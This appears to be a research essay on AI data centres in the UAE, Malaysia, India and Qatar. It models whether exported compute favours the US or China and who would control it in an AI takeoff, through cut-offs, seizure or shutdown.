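The first two buildings of Stargate UAE will hold the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. If OpenAI rents the whole site, it passes both tests easily. The site is harder to classify if G42 has 20% of it and rents out that part separately. That share is based on the reported split of chip imports, under which 20% would go to G42 and the rest to American operators.

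If G42 serves only Emirati users, c is zero and the ratio still rises. If it splits its part equally between Emirati users and Chinese tenants, c is 10%, and the site just passes because the limit is 11%. If Chinese tenants take all of G42's part, c is 20% and the site fails. With a world total of 15 million H100e, the ratio would then fall from 7.2 to 7.1, while the gap would grow by about 150,000 H100e. One site of this size run this way would hardly change the ratio, but a full 5 GW campus would.

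In Johor the result depends on the tenants. The table applies the same limit to several sites, on the assumption that all their chips are additional:

| Site and users | c | h | Limit on c | US-to-China ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, all OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 12.2% | Rises | Widens |
| Stargate UAE, 20% Emirati | 0% | 20% | 9.8% | Rises | Widens |
| Stargate UAE, 20% Chinese | 20% | 0% | 12.2% | Falls | Widens |
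| Johor site, 49% Chinese, the rest American | 49% | 0% | 12.2% | Falls | Widens slightly |
| Malaysia as a whole, half Chinese | 50% | 10% | 11.0% | Falls | Narrows |
| Johor cluster, all ByteDance | 100% | 0% | 12.2% | Falls | Narrows |

The fourth row shows the most that Nvidia's 49% cap on Chinese business would allow. The absolute gap stops growing at almost exactly that share, which is four times the limit for the ratio. The fifth row uses shares of electrical capacity because nobody has published the shares of AI chips. If Chinese companies use 45% of Malaysian capacity and local users 10%, the absolute gap would stay the same.

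A cluster rented entirely by ByteDance is a clear loss for the US side, and it can be large by Chinese standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100 equivalents. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would provide around 90,000 H100 equivalents.

For large sites, the US rule of November 2026 is much stricter than the test, since its licence-free allowance of about 760 H100e is only 0.3% of the compute in Stargate UAE's first two buildings. At a site with less than about 6,200 H100e, the allowance is more than 12.2% of the total, so a small operator can obey the rule and still fail the test. The average supplier to India's public pool, with roughly 2,700 chips, is in that range, although none is known to have Chinese tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted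 commercial recommender systems from the rule, but they count as Chinese use under the test.

The test also has to cover the chips' whole life. A chip that serves OpenAI for five years and a Chinese tenant for a sixth year has a leak share of 17%, which is over the limit, though the chip would be worth much less by then. Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the Gulf deals "almost impossible to reverse" because adversaries can more easily access American hardware once it is in a foreign data centre. That is right for chips that leave the country but slightly overstated for rentals, which an operator can end in a day.

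The test may be too harsh in two ways. It gives the US side no credit for compute the host uses, even when an Emirati ministry pays Microsoft for it and Microsoft spends the money on more chips. It also assumes that a Chinese tenant would otherwise have had no compute. A tenant that would have bought H200s under a US licence, or smuggled Blackwells, gains less from Johor than c suggests.

### When a chip abroad is one fewer at home

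So far, the test has assumed that K would not otherwise exist. If Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips, however, a chip for Abu Dhabi may come from an order for Texas. Let d be the share of K that the US bloc would otherwise have had at home. Its total is then U + (1 − c − h − d)K, and the limit becomes:

c < (1 − h − d) × C / (U + C)

A displaced chip therefore lowers the limit by the same amount as a chip the host uses. If half the chips are displaced, the limit falls from 12.2% to 6.1%, and to 3.7% if the host also uses 20%. If all are displaced, any leak or host use lowers the ratio. Similarly, the gap widens only if c is below (1 − h − d) / 2. At a Johor site with 49% Chinese tenants, displacing just 2% of the chips would stop the gap from growing.

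Placing chips abroad instead of in the United States does not reduce the US side's compute if the tenant is American. If OpenAI rents every chip at Stargate UAE and would otherwise have rented the same chips in Texas, it has the same amount of compute either way, though the chips in the UAE are closer to Iran. The US side loses compute when the host or China uses chips that an American company was waiting for.

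### Chips or power: which is scarcer?

Building a new data center in Riyadh does not ease the shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the three main bottlenecks in production, which are advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins a chip to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, and in November 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

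The January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China requires that production capacity for American users "will not be diverted" (Federal Register, 2026). US law has no such requirement for G42's purchases, although wafers used to make chips for Abu Dhabi are just as unavailable to American buyers.

There is also good evidence that difficulty getting power and permits delays American projects. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and, by CNBC's count, sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say limits on grid capacity, permits and political support in the United States are tightening. In their cost model, a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a data centre one year sooner. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from first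 place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

That ranking both helps and weakens the case for the Gulf. Finland and Canada are close American allies, so a company that can't build in Virginia could build in either country without adding much risk of leaks. A Gulf site would then displace an allied one. India would move up to second place if it shortened its timelines by a year, and the UAE would rank fourth if war delayed its sites by a year and a half.

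The best evidence on which shortage mattered more is where the chips went. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, from an average of 72% since 2022. It should have fallen if American companies had been running out of places to put chips. American sites evidently had room for most of the chips being made. Slow US licensing in the Gulf and unfinished buildings there may explain some of the rise, so it doesn't prove that every exported chip could have been installed in the United States. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that power was the tighter limit at that time.

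Gulf construction times support the same conclusion for 2026. The first two Stargate UAE buildings took about 19 months from announcement to completion and were still not running in early December. Oxagon in Saudi Arabia will not begin opening until late 2027. These sites could not have relieved a power shortage in the United States in 2026, because they had almost no working capacity. Chips that reach a country before its data centres are ready temporarily make matters worse, because they sit idle. The UAE announced its first batch in June, and if those chips were for Stargate UAE, they had been idle for five months by early December.

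So d was probably well over half for chips delivered in 2026. It could be much lower by 2028. The November votes mostly affect unbuilt data centres, so their full effect will come at about the time the larger Gulf and Indian sites are due to open. Chip production can also grow. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total compute doubled to 2 million H100e. Some of that growth may have taken wafers or memory from other designers, but a firm order from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh gives manufacturers a reason to expand. A Gulf order placed years ahead is more likely to add to the world's supply than one that Nvidia fills from current production.

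The timing matters most for chips that the hosts will control themselves, such as Qai's 100,000 of the 300,000 that Washington has promised to license for Qatar. If these are all Blackwells, they would provide about 250,000 H100e. Suppose that Qatari users take half and American customers the other half, with no Chinese tenants. If 70% of the chips would otherwise have gone to American data centres, the US side would have 50,000 H100e less than without the exports. If only 20% would have gone there, it would have 75,000 more.

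## Whom third-country compute would serve in a takeoff

In normal times, a rental contract determines who uses a chip. In a takeoff, when a few months' lead could be decisive, governments and companies would have much stronger reasons to break contracts. Officials and analysts disagree about whom the chips in Abu Dhabi, Johor and Jamnagar would then serve.

### Why the compute might join the American side

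US officials have mostly expected third-country compute to serve the United States. In 2025, Howard Lutnick promoted the Abu Dhabi campus by promising that American companies would run it. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, and presents this shift as unmistakable since Secretary of State Marco Rubio's tour of the Gulf.

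The case for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. American companies operate or rent most of the large new sites.
2. Washington can give those companies orders wherever their data centres are.
3. Hosts need American chips, software and support, and nobody else can supply them at the same scale.
4. Hosts will therefore side with Washington if they have to choose.

The first premise holds for Stargate UAE and most of the new capacity in India, but not for Malaysia, where Chinese tenants use about half the capacity. Core42 and Humain Cloud also choose their own customers. Supporters can correctly reply that, in the plans made public, most of the largest sites have American tenants.

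The legal premise is sounder. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so an operator gives its home state a "hook" into a foreign data centre. The host can object that it has jurisdiction too, because the building is on its territory. The review cautions that jurisdiction does not necessarily bring control. At an American-run site, though, the operator has the practical advantage, because its engineers can close an account from Seattle in minutes.

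Lawfare argued in 2025 that only the United States could supply the Gulf with chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of China's chips. It recommended that Washington use this leverage to restrict Gulf investment in Chinese AI. In 2024, for example, Aramco's venture capital arm had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese developer Zhipu.

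Just Security objects that Washington has since "handed away" its control over compute by letting G42 import chips without a licence. That slightly overstates the case, because BIS can still withdraw G42's exemption. But even full control over new chips does not force a host to choose Washington quickly, since the pressure to choose depends on how long the host can manage with the chips it already has.

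### Why hosts might stay neutral and bargain

Gulf leaders describe a larger role for their countries than hosting compute for American companies. The UAE's AI minister, quoted in Lawfare, wants it to be "the country that provides solutions" to states that cannot develop their own AI. A Saudi-based executive spoke of a "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China, according to Just Security. Malaysia's prime minister makes a more modest case, calling his country a trading nation that welcomes investment.

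*Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that the Gulf states are positioning themselves as a neutral AI hub and do not intend to permanently cut technological ties with China. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed preliminary agreements with several Chinese technology companies, and in October Alibaba's cloud business opened its second data centre in Dubai.

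The argument for neutrality starts from the hosts' control of the land, electricity and law on site. Each power wants access to these, or at least to deny them to the other. A host that commits to one side loses its bargaining power, so it should keep dealing with both and ask for more in return as compute becomes more valuable.

One objection is that controlling the building lets the host shut off the chips but not use them. Supporters can answer that the power to shut them off is enough for bargaining. If OpenAI needs every chip it has, Abu Dhabi could ask for access to OpenAI's newest models, or for a share of the site, in return for keeping the power on.

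A host's bargaining power depends on what other compute the tenant could use. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so the US government and American companies could redirect domestic chips from other work before giving in to a host. Losing the first two Stargate UAE buildings, with about 0.7% of the world's compute, would hurt OpenAI much more than it would hurt the United States.

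The other objection is that Washington may not tolerate neutrality. When it restricted Chinese tenants in November 2026, Malaysia told its data centre operators to comply within weeks. Defenders of neutrality can reply that Malaysia was protecting its future supply of chips, and that a host might care less about next year's chips if it expected the decisive events this year.

Some hosts are also trying to depend less on either the United States or China. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* presents Gulf partnerships as a way for European countries to diversify their sources of compute. ECFR cites as examples an Emirati-backed 1.4 GW campus in France and a supercomputing project in Italy that G42 is building with the Italian company iGenius. These projects would spread the UAE's investments, but France and Italy would host them, so Abu Dhabi could not cut off their electricity.

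Neutral hosts would also need AI models. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that cheap open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, offer Gulf states capable AI without geopolitical entanglements. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months in October 2026. A government can tolerate that lag now, but in a fast takeoff it might leave the government's models far behind the best closed ones.

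### Why the compute might leak to China

Many American critics of the Gulf deals expect some of the compute to end up serving China, and BIS restricted remote access in November 2026 to address the same danger. China could gain by using the chips or by stealing the models that run on them.

Chinese companies already have the staff, contracts and software to use data centres in Johor. When a takeoff begins, they could switch their rented chips from serving customers to AI research without shipping anything. An operator can lock them out in a day, but somebody would first have to recognise that a takeoff had begun, find the real tenant behind any resellers, and order the operator to act. If that takes three months, the tenant can do research throughout and keep the results.

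A thief who copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the trained model behaves, has the model. Just Security warns that protecting weights in the Gulf may become harder because the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" there.

American developers could in principle solve this by keeping their newest models in the United States and sending only ordinary customers' work to Abu Dhabi. Each chip that serves a customer there can free one at home for research, so the foreign site would still help the American side. But in a takeoff, AI models would also work as researchers, and a developer that wants as many of them as possible would be tempted to run its best model on every chip it has, including those abroad.

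A stolen model also needs chips to run on. China's own stock, roughly 2 million H100e at the start of 2026, could run many copies, and rented chips in Southeast Asia could run more. In a fast takeoff, the stolen model would soon fall behind its original developer's newer models, but if it were good at AI research, it could help Chinese developers build its successor.

All three outcomes could occur at once in different data centres, and the speed of the takeoff would affect each of them differently.

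### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

Suppose that a country has K units of compute out of a world total of W, and that W doubles every T months. Washington then stops all new deliveries. After m months, the country still has K, but the world has W × 2^(m/T). The country's share is now:

K / (W × 2^(m/T)) = (K/W) × 2^(−m/T)

It has therefore kept 2^(−m/T) of its original share. If T is seven months, that is 55% after six months and 9% after 24.

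The seven-month figure comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures sales, not the total stock, but *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the recent growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which implies a doubling time of 8.7 months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable current value of T.

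Li also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw compute. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every 5.5 months. Newer chips run agents better than their peak speed suggests, so a country without them falls behind faster in the number of agents it can run than in raw compute.

| Share kept after a cut-off | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
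| Compute, older estimate (T = 7) | 74% | 55% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Compute, current estimate (T = 9) | 79% | 63% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Capacity to run agents (T = 5.5) | 69% | 47% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

Davidson's 2023 simulation gave a median takeoff of three years. If Washington cut off a host country's chip supply at the start of a takeoff that long, the host would finish with 6% of its original share of compute, and whoever controlled the supply would have got its way long before then. In a six-month takeoff, the host would still have 63% of its original share. Washington's threat to cut off supply would then have little effect, and the people who could use the chips already installed would matter most.

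A host can also prepare for a cut-off by doubling its stock just beforehand. This gains it exactly T months, because its share takes that long to fall back to where it started. G42 could gain about nine months by doubling its stock just before its exemption ends in April 2027, if Nvidia could supply the chips and Khazna could power them.

The formula leaves out broken chips and smuggled replacements, and it assumes that T stays the same during the takeoff. If AI makes chip factories more productive, T gets shorter and a cut-off works faster. If AI improves only software, T barely changes, and better algorithms make each old chip more useful. The host would benefit only if it could get the algorithms, which American developers would probably keep to themselves.

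### What one cluster can do

The cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia had about 36,000 B200 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 2.25×10^15 operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, and 35% is a plausible figure. The whole cluster would then perform:

36,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.8×10^19 operations per second

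At that rate it would complete 10^26 operations in about 41 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut this to around three weeks.

That is enough to train a frontier model by one standard. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the company's training data with OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

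"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Kaplan also attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. ByteDance does not have Anthropic's methods, so the same number of operations would probably give it a weaker model.

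A cluster that can train one strong model may still be far too small for a takeoff, in which many AI systems would be running research experiments all the time.

Suppose a serious test of a new idea takes 10^24 operations, or 1% of the training run above. The Malaysian cluster could complete one in about ten hours, or roughly 900 a year if it did nothing else. If 10,000 AI researchers shared it, each would get one test every 11 years. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 20 times as large and could complete about 18,000 tests a year, or nearly two for each of the 10,000 researchers.

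If much smaller experiments of 10^21 operations are good enough, each of the 10,000 researchers could run about 90 a year on the Malaysian cluster. The evidence is still mixed on whether experiments that small are good enough.

The AI researchers also need compute for their own thinking. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide, but this figure assumes cheap models. Agents that do frontier research would probably use expensive models and think for longer. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, but it shows how quickly research can use up spare compute.

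### Shutdown, seizure and remote disabling

In a crisis, the host country and Washington could each act against a data centre. The times below are rough judgements, except the one for the cut-off, which is based on the nine-month doubling time.

| Action | Who could take it | Time to take effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Host | Hours | Nobody can use the chips |
| Seize the chips and install new software | Host | Probably weeks or months | Host can run open-weight models |
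| Close accounts and delete models | Washington, through American operators | Minutes to hours | Models are safer, and the users lose access |
| Withdraw repairs and software updates | Washington, through suppliers | Months | Host's compute slowly declines |
| Stop new chips | Washington | Nine months to halve the host's share | Installed chips keep working |
| Disable the chips themselves | Apparently nobody in 2026 | None | Would need new technology |

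Shutting down the compute is the host's simplest option. The host would then lose its rent and probably its supply of new chips, so threatening a shutdown is more useful than carrying it out. A fast takeoff strengthens the threat because the tenant loses more with each month without the compute and has less time to replace it.

Seizure is more attractive in theory, since the host would keep the compute. It would be easiest with Nvidia servers, which many companies know how to run. Engineers with physical access could erase them and install their own software, but they would also have to rebuild the network settings, keep the cooling running and find spare parts. Google's chips would be much harder to use without Google's software and staff. In either case the host would probably not get the tenant's models, because a careful operator encrypts the weights and can delete the keys from abroad.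 The host might then spend two months of a six-month takeoff restarting the site, and have only models that were already half a year behind when the takeoff began.

Washington's fastest option is an order to an American operator. This would work well at a Microsoft site in the UAE or Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, but less well at Core42, Humain Cloud or Aolani, which hold their own passwords. Those companies might still obey to protect their future chip supply, but the threat of losing it carries less weight in a fast takeoff.

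Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. If such chips became standard, Washington could cut off a host's installed compute as well as its new deliveries, even in a short takeoff. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and argued against adding any, because hackers could find and use them. The proposal would also give every host a reason to buy from someone else, and it would not affect the millions of chips already installed.

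Each side would also have a reason to act early. A host that expected Washington to close its accounts might take over the site first, and an operator that feared a takeover might delete its models at the first sign of one. A written agreement on what each side may do in an emergency could reduce this risk, but the published terms of the Gulf deals do not include one. Neither government could do much about an attack by a third party, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as targets.

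### Third countries in takeoff scenarios

These countries have a very small role in the best-known takeoff scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival. China steals the American company's model but stays behind, partly because it has fewer chips. India is among the countries that call for a pause. The story would be different if China could run the stolen model on tens of thousands of rented chips in Johor, or if Abu Dhabi threatened to switch off part of the American company's compute.

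Papers on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, also concentrate on the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) limits the possible first developers to well-resourced states that control AI labs, data centres and chip plants. The UAE and Malaysia have the data centres but no leading chip plants, so they would not qualify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both China and the United States have a vital interest in avoiding a race. Even if both papers are right about who could build superintelligence first, a country that could not win the race might still affect who does.

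*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes other countries in its proposed treaty mainly to bring them under control. It predicts that the United States and China could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work, with sanctions if necessary. It seems plausible that sanctions could cut off a host's supply of new chips, since no host can make its own. Stopping a host's work quickly would be harder, because it could keep using its installed chips for months or years.

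Writers on middle powers credit these countries with more influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "technological swing states" can mediate between the United States and China and certify what each is doing, because the two cannot reliably verify each other's AI capabilities. A host with both American and Chinese tenants seems well placed to do this if it knows what its own data centres are used for, but in December 2026 Malaysia was still asking Washington which companies had imported advanced chips.

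Much of this literature is about kinds of power other than holding compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares countries' AI rules and checks whether a developer headquartered in each country has trained a frontier model, so a data centre full of foreign tenants does not count. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by the Carnegie researchers who modelled the cost of Gulf data centres, sets out four possible futures for such countries, which is sensible when nobody knows how fast AI will advance.

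Kaplan's figures make it harder to leave the third countries out of any agreement. backslashN calls the figures bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a capable model may need less compute than those proposals assumed. At the speed and utilisation used above, about 4,000 B200s drawing around 9 MW could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Malaysia's data centres were already drawing more than 100 times that much power in March 2026. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore also need inspectors in Johor, which would require Malaysia's permission.
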